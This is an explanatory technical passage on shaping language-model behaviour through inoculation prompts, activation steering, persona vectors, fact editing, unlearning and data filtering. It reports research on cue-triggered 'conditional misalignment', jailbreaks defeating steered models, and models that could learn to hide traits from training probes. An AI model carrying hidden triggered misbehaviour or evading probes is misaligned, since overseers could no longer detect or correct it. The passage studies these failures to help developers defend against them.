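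To avoid relying on a prompt, they first train a separate adapter to produce the unwanted trait. They attach it and keep it frozen while a second adapter learns the task, then discard the first. The method worked in all three setups where prompting couldn't produce the trait. But versions that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly usually preserved less of the wanted one. The results across the nine setups were too uncertain to show how much better the adapters were than existing methods.

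### When a remedy hides the behaviour

Dubiński and colleagues tested three of these remedies with questions that resembled the training data. They mixed bad examples with good ones, trained on good examples afterwards, and used inoculation prompts. They also tested the security-class dataset again. The table gives the share of misaligned answers:

| Training data | Model | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue |
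|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4–8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chats | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chats | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

For the models trained on ordinary insecure code, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. For the model trained on code for teaching, it was a statement that the answer was for a class. The researchers call the result *conditional misalignment*, because the broad bad behaviour remains but appears only in certain contexts. Even 10 per cent harmless data made GPT-4o look almost normal on the usual questions.

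The fish recipes are the closest parallel to the company's problem. Every recipe with fish contained a poisonous ingredient, and every other recipe was safe. Although the training data contained only recipes, the model sometimes gave harmful advice on making money in the maritime industry, while its advice on making money quickly was normal. (The range in the table comes from three selected questions, each with a 0 per cent rate in its ordinary version.) Contrasting examples can therefore confine a behaviour, but the model may generalise from them to a wider set of situations than the developer intended.

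Further training on harmless chats worked much better. With the same cue, the model trained on data that was 90 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 25 per cent of the time, compared with 0.41 per cent for the model later trained on 10,000 harmless examples. The second rate is small, but still about ten times that model's rate on ordinary questions.

The speed of such a repair can be misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a few good examples erased misalignment almost immediately, then that differences in response length largely explained this. Once the lengths were equalised, the models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

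Inoculation left the least predictable cues. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler answers with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This suppressed the persona in nine of ten training runs when the test had no system prompt. Without inoculation, the model had called itself Hitler 31 per cent of the time. But when the researchers restored the training instruction, the inoculated models called themselves Hitler almost every time. Some also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A different inoculation prompt left only cues that closely resembled its own wording, so the choice of prompt can matter a lot.

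Anthropic's reinforcement learning may reduce this problem because the model learns from its own responses and the training includes written reasoning. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, the inoculation prompt later triggered misalignment in 11.6 per cent of answers if the model had written the training responses itself, and in 21.6 per cent if another model had. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, training on examples with reasoning lowered the rate from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent. But these experiments used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. Anthropic also measured its reduction of 75 to 90 per cent without the inoculation prompt, so that figure doesn't show how much misalignment the prompt could bring back.

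A developer who knows the training data can use it to design tests. The company could ask for condolence letters in the same format as its essay prompts, and repeat the requests with any system prompt it used during training. It should also test the assistant in agentic tasks, such as sending a message on a user's behalf, even if all its training examples were conversations. This is harder for a developer who starts from someone else's model, because the cues may come from data the developer has never seen.

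## Changing internal representations directly

The methods so far change the training examples or the reward, without specifying how the model should change internally to produce the new behaviour. A developer with access to a model's weights can also look for the model's representation of a concept, such as flattery, and change that. This gives the developer some control over how the behaviour changes. But a model's representation of flattery isn't separate from the rest of what it represents.

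### Activation steering

As a model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. In Qwen2.5-14B the list has 5,120 entries. Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in the space of these lists, so moving the activations one way makes the output more flattering and moving them the other way makes it less so. Activation steering uses this in four steps:

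1. Run the model on examples with the concept and examples without it, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Average each set, subtract the second average from the first, and scale the result to length 1. This is the direction $v$.
3. While the model writes, replace its activations $h$ at that layer with $h' = h + \alpha v$.
4. Try several values of $\alpha$ on held-out prompts and keep the best. A negative value reduces the concept, and too large a value in either direction produces garbled text.

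Suppose a layer had only two activations. Two flattering responses give (3, 4) and (5, 2), which average (4, 3). Two candid responses give (0, −2) and (2, 0), which average (1, −1). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives $v$ = (0.6, 0.8).

Now the model is about to flatter someone, and its activations are (2, 3). Their position along $v$ is 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8, or 3.6. With $\alpha$ = −2, steering moves them to (0.8, 1.4), and the flattery reading falls by 2, to 1.6. But suppose the model represents warmth along the direction $w$ = (1, 0). The warmth reading falls too, from 2 to 0.8. In general, steering by $\alpha$ along $v$ moves the reading for any other concept by

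$$\alpha\,(v \cdot w)$$

This is zero only when the two directions are at right angles. Here $v \cdot w$ is 0.6, so warmth falls by 1.2.

The company could try to protect warmth by removing the part of $v$ that lies along $w$, which leaves the direction (0, 1). Moving the activations 2.5 units in the opposite direction gives (2, 0.5), which lowers the flattery reading to the same 1.6 and leaves warmth at 2. But this also changes the reading of a third concept that the company didn't consider, perhaps formality, which lies along (−0.8, 0.6). This concept is at right angles to the original $v$ but not to its replacement, so its reading drops from 0.2 to −1.3.

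A real layer has room to protect many concepts at once. With 5,120 dimensions, two random directions have a dot product of only about 0.014 in size, so unrelated concepts can be nearly at right angles. Flattery and warmth are related, however, so their directions may overlap more. The examples can also add overlap. If the flattering responses in step 1 were all longer than the candid ones, $v$ will partly encode length. Comparisons have the same problem when two attributes always vary together.

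A second operation, projection, removes whatever the activations contain along $v$:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

In the example, projection moves (2, 3) to (−0.16, 0.12), where the flattery reading is zero. Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, while projection subtracts more from activations that contain more of the concept.

### Comparing steering with prompting and fine-tuning

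*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The steered model had to answer ordinary instructions while bringing in a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

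They also tested how well each method could detect a concept in a passage. The detection score is the chance that a passage with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small adapter (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Direction trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
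| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The difference of means detected concepts as well as any other method but was poor at producing them. A direction that a developer can use to detect a model's flattery may therefore be much less useful for stopping it. Increasing the steering strength lowered the instruction-following score for every steering method, and in the earlier layers it eventually lowered the concept score as well.

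The sparse autoencoders did worst of these five. They split activations into many thousands of unnamed features, which a language model has to label. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that bad labels were partly responsible for the poor result, and a later study supports this. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With tags from several forums, the features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as the LoRA baseline, but less well than prompting.

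Jørgensen and Hansen discarded features that seemed to have little influence on the output, then kept only the 50 that best matched a tag. Their results therefore show that some features steer well, but give less assurance that a developer will find a good one for a particular concept. The researchers describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than in products.

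AxBench is also a strange test of precise control. Goyal and Daumé point out in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that it requires the concept even where it makes no sense in the answer, and that it doesn't measure what happens to related behaviours. Prompting has an advantage because developers trained these models to follow instructions. Even so, the company should try telling its assistant to be candid before building anything more elaborate, and use the result as the baseline for the other methods.

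### How common side effects are

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour affects others, which AxBench did not. They listed 67 behaviours, from conciseness to the detection of harmful intent, and built a steering direction for each in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, 47 to 52 of the directions reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. They steered along each of these directions at five strengths and had another model score every response for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

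Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs tested showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 for each behaviour steered. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the usable range of steering strengths, while steering in random directions moved scores by only about 0.007. Roughly 64 per cent of the variation followed one pattern, in which steering tended to make the model either more expansive, with more initiative and longer explanations, or more terse. A company that steers its assistant away from flattery should therefore check whether its feedback has also become shorter and less thorough.

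The dot product in the worked example predicted these effects poorly. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in side effects, and the best of five variants explained 23 per cent. One reason is that $v \cdot w$ is the same whichever direction is used for steering, while the actual side effects often differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs.

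The layers after the steering point make this possible. Suppose that in the two-dimensional model, where the original flattery and warmth directions have a dot product of 0.6, the later layers keep the first activation and subtract 1.5 times it from the second. One unit of flattery, (0.6, 0.8), becomes (0.6, −0.1), which raises the warmth reading by 0.6. One unit of warmth, (1, 0), becomes (1, −1.5), which lowers the flattery reading by 0.6.

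Ong and colleagues turned this idea into a forecast that needs no steering at all. From one or two thousand ordinary responses, they fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts the activations at a later layer from those at the steering layer. They also trained a probe $r_j$ to recognise each behaviour $j$ at the later layer. The predicted effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ is then

$$(W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

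For the 10 per cent of effects it predicted to be largest, this method got the sign right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. It was worse at predicting size. Some behaviours react to almost any steering, and picking those behaviours identified the largest effects better than the forecasts did. The forecasts are good enough to decide what to test first, but they get too many signs wrong to replace the tests. A language model produced all the scores, and when people rated the responses blind, they reproduced its ordering for only four of 15 prominent behaviours.

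### When the side effect appears only under attack

Measuring more behaviours on ordinary prompts may still not be enough. Goyal and Daumé steered four small models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. They tested five steering methods and gave each a way to preserve refusals of harmful requests. One method makes the correction from the worked example, by removing the steering direction's component along the direction for justified refusals.

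These are the results for that method. The safety scores come from a model trained to detect harmful content, and 1 is the safest. For the last column, the researchers preceded the harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

| Model | Answers harmless requests | Safety on harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 → 0.93 | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.55 → 0.30 |
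| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.60 → 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.92 → 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.63 → 0.72 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.50 |

Steering weakened the models' safety, as the jailbreak results show. A developer who looked only at the first two columns would miss this and conclude that the change was precise, especially as scores for general knowledge and mathematics also hardly changed. The other four methods showed the same pattern, often with a larger loss of safety.

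The activations suggest that this happens because a jailbreak moves a harmful request into the region where the model represents harmless ones, and steering makes the model more compliant with everything in that region. The two directions may be at right angles for the prompts the developer used to find them and still interfere on adversarial prompts. Tuning the steering on known jailbreaks might help, but Goyal and Daumé doubt that the benefit would carry over to new ones.

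### Whether a steering edit survives further training

Steering normally happens each time the model runs. A developer can also build a projection into the weights, by changing every matrix $W$ that writes to the layer's output:

$$W' = W - v v^{\top} W$$

The new matrix gives the same output as before, minus the part along $v$, so users of the model don't need any extra software. However, they may fine-tune the model.

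Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, made two such edits to five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit suppressed refusals, and the other, a variant that strengthens a direction, made answers shorter. The researchers then fine-tuned the edited models on ordinary data, using either supervised fine-tuning or RLHF.

| Average over five models | Before the edit | After the edit | Then supervised fine-tuning | Then RLHF |
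|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers (tokens) | 108 | 61 | 69 | 59 |

Most of the refusal behaviour came back, even though only about 0.1 per cent of the supervised examples contained refusals. Brevity lasted better on average, probably because little in the data worked against it, but in one model it disappeared completely. The table doesn't show that RLHF is less likely to undo an edit than supervised fine-tuning, because the two used different data and the RLHF data worked against the edit much more weakly.

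Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79 per cent of any edit to the weights, even in models that had gone back to refusing. Those models must have started refusing through some other mechanism, which Glass and colleagues didn't trace. A developer who checked the weights would find the edit in place and might wrongly conclude that it was still working. The edit had only suppressed refusals, and as in the relearning experiments, very little data brought them back. Anyone who fine-tunes a steered model should measure the steered behaviour again afterwards.

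### Steering during fine-tuning

A developer can intervene on a model's activations during training to keep it from learning an unwanted trait, rather than correcting the finished model. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed one way to do this in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Given a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, a language model writes instructions that encourage the trait, instructions that discourage it, and questions that bring it out. The target model answers the questions under both sets of instructions, and the difference between its mean activations for the two sets of responses is the trait's persona vector. When the researchers fine-tuned models on flawed data, the shift in the models' activations along this vector correlated strongly with how much of the trait they picked up.

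Subtracting the vector from the finished model reduced the trait but also lowered the model's general ability. *Preventative steering*, which adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards, worked better. The reasoning is the same as for inoculation prompting. Suppose fitting the training examples requires a flattery reading of 3.6 and the model's reading is 1.6. If the developer adds $2v$ throughout training, the reading is already 3.6, so training on the examples doesn't push the weights to change in that respect. When the developer removes the vector, the reading returns to 1.6.

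The sign of the steering vector matters. Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, discussed below, cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which steering *away* from a bad persona during fine-tuning raised broad misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent. Their explanation is that training compensates for the steering, and the compensation remains when the steering stops. The experiment used one small model and a single training run for each setting, but the result fits the logic of preventative steering.

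In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025), Casademunt, Juang and colleagues looked for directions in a model's activations that a fine-tuning task was likely to change. They interpreted these directions by examining the text that activated them most, and picked out those unrelated to the intended task. During fine-tuning they projected the selected directions out of the activations, so the model had to learn the task without them. In models trained on insecure code, this cut misaligned answers about tenfold while the models still learned the coding task. Someone has to recognise the unwanted concept among the candidates, but the method doesn't need examples of the behaviour to be avoided.

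### The persona-subspace experiment

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, asked where such a projection has to act. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same response under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful, so the difference in activations reflected only who was supposed to be speaking. From many such differences, he took the four strongest directions in each of four subjects, including code and sports. The resulting subspaces overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would, and they existed before any harmful fine-tuning.

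He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice and projected the subspace out of either the activations or the weight gradient, which determines how each training step changes the weights.

| Intervention during fine-tuning | Broad misalignment without it | Broad misalignment with it | Narrow trained behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection out of the activations | 27.7% | 0.0% | 0.902 → 0.000 |
| Projection out of the weight gradient | 26.7% | 26.6% | 0.902 → 0.819 |

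Projecting a random subspace of the same size out of the activations left misalignment at 27.5 per cent, so the choice of subspace mattered. Adding the subspace's direction to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

The contrast between the two rows suggests that blocking changes to the weights along a direction doesn't stop the activations from moving along it. A layer computes its output as $Wz$, where $z$ is its input, so the output's component along $v$ is $v^{\top}Wz$. Projecting $v$ out of the gradient keeps $v^{\top}W$ fixed, but training can still change $z$ by altering earlier layers in other directions. For example, if $v^{\top}W$ is (1, 0) and $z$ changes from (0.5, 2) to (3, 2), the component rises from 0.5 to 3. DPO made GPT-2 less toxic in a similar way, by shifting the inputs to toxic neurons. Projecting $v$ out of the activations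 also prevents this kind of change, at least in the layers where the developer applies it.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The activation runs trained seven kinds of weight matrix and the gradient runs trained two, so Nadaf compares each only with its own control. The last column also shows a serious drawback. Projecting the activations prevented the narrow behaviour, giving bad advice on the training topic, as well as its spread. Both columns use the same alignment score, so an intervention that improves every answer would lower both. Giving reckless advice on one topic may itself depend on the reckless persona. Casademunt and colleagues preserved their model's narrow behaviour, writing insecure code, perhaps because it depends less on the directions they removed.

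Intervening after training was less effective. Projecting the subspace out of the finished model's activations removed about 36 per cent of the misalignment, and three edits to the finished weights failed to remove it. Nadaf also tried to keep fine-tuning away from a related set of directions in the weights. This reduced misalignment somewhat, but it also weakened the model's preference for portraying a bad character convincingly when a prompt asked for one. That preference fell from 9.31 to 3.50 on his scale, whereas it was 9.56 when he blocked random directions instead. The company should therefore test whether its assistant can still write a sycophantic character. All these results come from one researcher's work on one 14-billion-parameter model.

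### Intentional design

Goodfire's February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using interpretability to select what a model learns from each example. It describes a text in which the model solves a mathematics problem while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts teaches both the mathematics and the pirate speech. Goodfire's researchers used a sparse autoencoder to divide the training update into features with readable labels, and found changes to mathematics, pirate speech, and incidental habits such as starting sentences with "So". In principle, a developer could keep the changes to mathematics and discard the rest, using only a written complaint about the pirate speech.

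Goodfire warns against discarding a feature the obvious way, by projecting its direction out of the gradient, because if the data reward a concept, the model will eventually find another way to express it. Nadaf's second row is consistent with that warning. Goodfire's principle is "not to fight against gradient descent", and it lists preventative steering and concept ablation fine-tuning among its influences. The company says it has algorithms that can make the selection, but its essay doesn't describe them or report how well they handle the pirate example. Goodfire also admits that a developer could solve this toy problem with matched pairs and DPO.

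The essay's more concrete example concerns hallucination, in which a model states things that are false or made up. A probe detects likely hallucinations, and reinforcement learning rewards responses that the probe does not flag. The probe runs on a frozen copy of the model from before this training. *Features as Rewards* (2026), which matches the essay's description of forthcoming work, reports that the pipeline reduced hallucinations by 58 per cent, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of using a capable language model as the judge.

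Many safety researchers distrust this kind of training. If a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects a bad trait, the model can earn the same reward by losing the trait or by representing it in a form that the probe doesn't detect. The second outcome is worse than not training against the probe at all, because the model keeps the trait and the developer can no longer detect it. The same objection applies to choosing which parts of a training update to keep. A developer can discard only the parts they have identified and labelled correctly, and the model may still learn the unwanted trait from the rest.

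Goodfire accepts that naive versions fail in this way, but says fairly simple changes have prevented it in its own experiments. One of these is the frozen copy. The model in training can rearrange its own activations but not the copy's, which it influences only through the text it writes. To get a false reward, it would have to find wording that misleads the probe, which is still possible, as with any reward model. Goodfire says the method has held up over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. The probe also still worked on the trained model's own activations, and *Features as Rewards* likewise found it as accurate there as on the original model.

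This is evidence against the claim that such training always ruins the tool. But it covers only one trait, and outsiders can check the facts for that trait. A trait like deception is harder to verify, so a developer would have more trouble finding out that the probe had stopped working. Goodfire suggests training with some interpretability methods and keeping others for testing, but concedes that the most successful methods share assumptions and could share blind spots. It calls all such solutions hypothetical for now. Goodfire also sells interpretability tools and announced a funding round in the same month, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that these tools belong in training.

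### Editing single facts

Steering changes a general tendency, but a developer may want to change one fact, such as who runs a company. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, which changes a single fact by editing one weight matrix.

They first looked for the place where a model retrieves a fact. They gave it a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the representation of "Space Needle" so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", and then restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring the middle layers at the last token of the subject did most to bring the answer back. ROME treats a matrix $W$ in one of those layers as a memory that turns a key $k$, which represents the subject, into a value $Wk$, which represents what the model knows about it. The researchers computed a value $v_*$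 that would produce the new answer and changed the matrix so that the subject's key $k_*$ leads to it:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ describes which keys are common in ordinary text, and including it makes the edit disturb those keys less.

The geometry is the same as in steering. For simplicity, we leave out $C$ and assume all keys have length 1. If the key for the Louvre has a dot product of 0.6 with the key for the Eiffel Tower, an edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's stored location to Rome also changes the Louvre's value by 60 per cent as much, in the same direction. Researchers therefore tested specificity early on. Goyal and Daumé note that these researchers required an edit to leave unrelated knowledge unchanged, even other facts about the same subject.

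*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) followed ROME with MEMIT, which spreads each change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the layer where restoring activations recovers a fact doesn't predict which layer is best to edit. An edit may work well even if researchers haven't found where the model stores the fact.

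A larger problem is that facts imply other facts. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is in Italy, and a visitor from Paris has to cross a border to see it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues tested 5,000 edits for such consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). The editing methods often changed the fact itself but not what followed from it. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better, which suggests that the models could work out the consequences when the prompt contained the fact. An edit to one matrix changes what the model retrieves for "Eiffel Tower", but a question about Italian landmarks may never trigger that retrieval.

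Damage also builds up when edits are applied one after another. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli tested this with ROME and MEMIT in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024). The models slowly lost earlier edits and other abilities, then broke down abruptly. Each edit slightly disturbs the keys around it, and the next edit does not correct this.

Newer methods try to prevent that interference. Fang, Jiang and colleagues' *AlphaEdit* (2024) projects each update so that it doesn't change the values for a large sample of keys, which represent knowledge the model should keep. In the example, the Louvre's value doesn't change if its key is in the sample. Adding this step improved most of the methods they tested, by 36.7 per cent on average. Knowledge outside the sample doesn't have this protection. Wang, Li and colleagues' *WISE* (2024) leaves the original weights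 alone and stores edits in a separate copy of one layer's memory, with a rule that selects which copy to use for each question. The developer must ensure that the rule selects the edited copy for every question the edit should affect.

Reported success rates for model editing can overstate how well it works. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang, Fei Sun and colleagues found that many tests had given the edited model the correct beginning of the answer and asked it only for the next token. When the models had to write the whole answer, average success for a single edit was 38.5 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier reports, and methods failed badly after 1,000 edits in a row. A developer with a handful of facts to correct should test the edited model on full answers, rewordings, implied facts and similar subjects. If the facts change often, putting them in the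 prompt is easier and probably more reliable.

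## Removing a capability with unlearning, data filtering or dedicated parameters

Making flattery rare is enough for the company with the flattering assistant, but the hospital that found patient records in its model's training text needs the records removed, because a model that declines to recite them may still contain them. A developer who publishes a model's weights also needs to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, since anyone who downloads the weights could undo its suppression with further training. Both can try to remove the information from the finished model, keep it out of the training text, or make the model store it in parameters that they later delete.

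### Unlearning with RMU

The simplest way to make a model forget a set of texts is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse, adjusting the parameters until the texts become improbable. It does nothing to protect the model's other knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with papers on sensitive biology. The model's score on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, fell from 83.2 to 25.0 per cent, the score expected from guessing. But its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell, from 82.4 to 28.1 per cent, and it could no longer solve any problems in a school mathematics test.

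Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced a more careful method in 2024, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It uses a forget set of texts that contain the unwanted knowledge and a retain set of other texts, and its loss has a term for each:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \text{forget}}\big\|\phi_\theta(t) - c\,u\big\|^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{t \sim \text{retain}}\big\|\phi_\theta(t) - \phi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t)\big\|^2$$

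Here $\phi_\theta(t)$ is the model's list of activations at a chosen layer as it processes token $t$. The first term pushes the activations for forget text towards $c\,u$, where $u$ is a random direction and $c$ is a fixed number. Activations near $c\,u$ should be useless to the later layers. The second term, weighted by α, keeps the activations for retain text close to $\phi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t)$, their values before unlearning. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) follows earlier work in setting $c$ to 7.5 and α to 1,200. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes a variant that adjusts $c$ to the size of the activations for the forget text.

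Suppose the layer had only two activations, the random target were (0, 5), and a forget token produced (3, 1). The squared distance to the target is 9 + 16 = 25, and training reduces it. If this also shifts a retain token's activations from (1, 2) to (1.1, 2), the squared shift is only 0.01, but multiplying it by α gives 12. The loss therefore penalizes even small changes to activations on the retain text.

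Now suppose both texts produce the same activations, (3, 1), because the model represents both as virology. One term then pulls that point toward the random target while the other holds it in place. With α at 1,200, the best compromise moves the point only 1/1,201 of the way to the target, so the model forgets almost nothing. A smaller α would increase forgetting, but it would increase damage to the knowledge meant to be kept by the same amount.

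Real texts fall between these extremes. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* notes that harmful and harmless texts from the same field activate heavily overlapping regions of a model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) applied three unlearning methods, including RMU, to six models that differed in how well they separated the two kinds of text, and concluded that less separation makes the side effects of unlearning worse.

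### Why the knowledge comes back

RMU can look very precise immediately after unlearning. In tests by Jin and colleagues, it lowered Qwen3.5's WMDP-Bio score from 83.2 to 44.1 per cent and left its MMLU score at 82.4 per cent.

They then fine-tuned the unlearned model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, with the life-science material removed. The WMDP-Bio score rose to 78.3 per cent. In another model, Intern-S2, it rose from 37.4 to 82.0 per cent, 2.5 points below the original model's score after the same fine-tuning. This data could hardly have taught either model the missing biology, so most of the knowledge must have remained after unlearning.

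This is partly because the loss is low as soon as the activations at one layer move to the random target, whether or not the weights that store the facts have changed. Further training then only has to undo the redirection, much as it removed the wrappers in the letter-counting models. Other methods have the same weakness. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer can consistently undo existing techniques for making a finished model resist further training.

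A developer can try to leave the hidden knowledge behind by training a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the unlearned model, the teacher. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) does this with teachers that were unlearned using RMU or a method that makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. Learning only from outputs is a weakness of RLHF, but it helps here because the student is unlikely to learn knowledge that the teacher no longer expresses.

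The developer has to pay to train the student, and the student may copy any damage that unlearning did to the teacher. O'Brien and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept, since the students had at most 500 million parameters and the durability tests stopped after 500 fine-tuning steps.

### Filtering the pretraining data

If a model never reads a text, there is nothing to unlearn. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about sensitive biology. They filtered the data as follows:

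1. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 relevant papers. After a second check, 6,178 terms remained.
2. A program searched every training document for these terms and flagged any document that contained at least two. This was 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents.
3. The strong filter removed every flagged document. A weaker version, used for the last 50 billion tokens, passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and removed only those it judged relevant.

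Even when the researchers used the classifier throughout, filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

A model can score 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a test that scores each answer separately, which prevents the model from comparing the options. Guessing scores about 25 per cent on all of these tests.

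| Training data | WMDP-Bio, options visible | WMDP-Bio, answers scored separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter, then the weaker one | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models scored near chance when they couldn't compare options, and lost little general knowledge. They substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the relevant papers, more than ten times as much as models with the best post-training safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles restored nothing in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, which, like RMU, redirects a finished model's activations.

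O'Brien and colleagues point out that 300 million tokens isn't a large amount, and that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run many more. They expect the supply of good training text to be the main obstacle, since building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000.

The hospital could filter its patient records out of the pretraining data the same way, but it would have to pretrain the model again. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a $476,000 computing contract, and their models were small and deliberately uncompetitive.

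The company with the flattering assistant has less to gain from filtering. O'Brien and colleagues contrast their success with earlier attempts to filter out toxic text, which sometimes made it easier to elicit bad behaviour from the resulting models. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for tendencies that require no special knowledge. Flattery seems to be such a tendency, since a model can learn to praise from ordinary conversation.

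### The cost of imperfect labels

On a labelled test set, the keyword list found 98 per cent of the relevant documents (recall), but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were relevant (precision).

Precision is probably much lower on ordinary web text, because about 36 per cent of the test documents were relevant, far more than on the web as a whole. Suppose one web document in 200 is relevant. The list would flag 8.4 per cent of all documents, but only 0.49 per cent would be both flagged and relevant, even though the list finds 98 per cent of relevant documents. About 94 per cent of the documents it removed would be harmless.

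The relevant documents that the filter missed may matter more. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained on about 410 million documents. If one in 200 were relevant, a miss rate of 2 per cent would leave about 40,000 relevant documents in the data, more than the 24,453 papers used for the fine-tuning attacks. The test results suggest that these models learned little from the documents the filter missed, but a larger model might learn more from the same number.

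### Selective Gradient Masking

Selective Gradient Masking tolerates such labelling errors better. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) developed it from gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues had proposed the year before. The model trains on the unwanted text, but the training procedure controls which parameters learn from it.

Before training, the developer reserves a few parts of every layer for the unwanted knowledge. These are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and neurons. The developer then sorts the training text into three groups. For a model that should lose biology, the procedure is:

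| Training text | Reserved parameters | All other parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Learn | Used, but their gradients are zero |
| Confidently labelled as something else | Switched off | Learn |
| Everything else | Learn | Learn |

Suppose the network had one reserved weight of 0.2 and one ordinary weight of 0.5, and training on a biology article would normally raise each by 0.1. With masking, the reserved weight rises to 0.3 and the ordinary one stays at 0.5. At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved weight to zero, which deletes what the network learned from the article.

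Training on some of the other text with the reserved parameters switched off prepares the rest of the network to work without them. Otherwise, deleting them could also damage general abilities.

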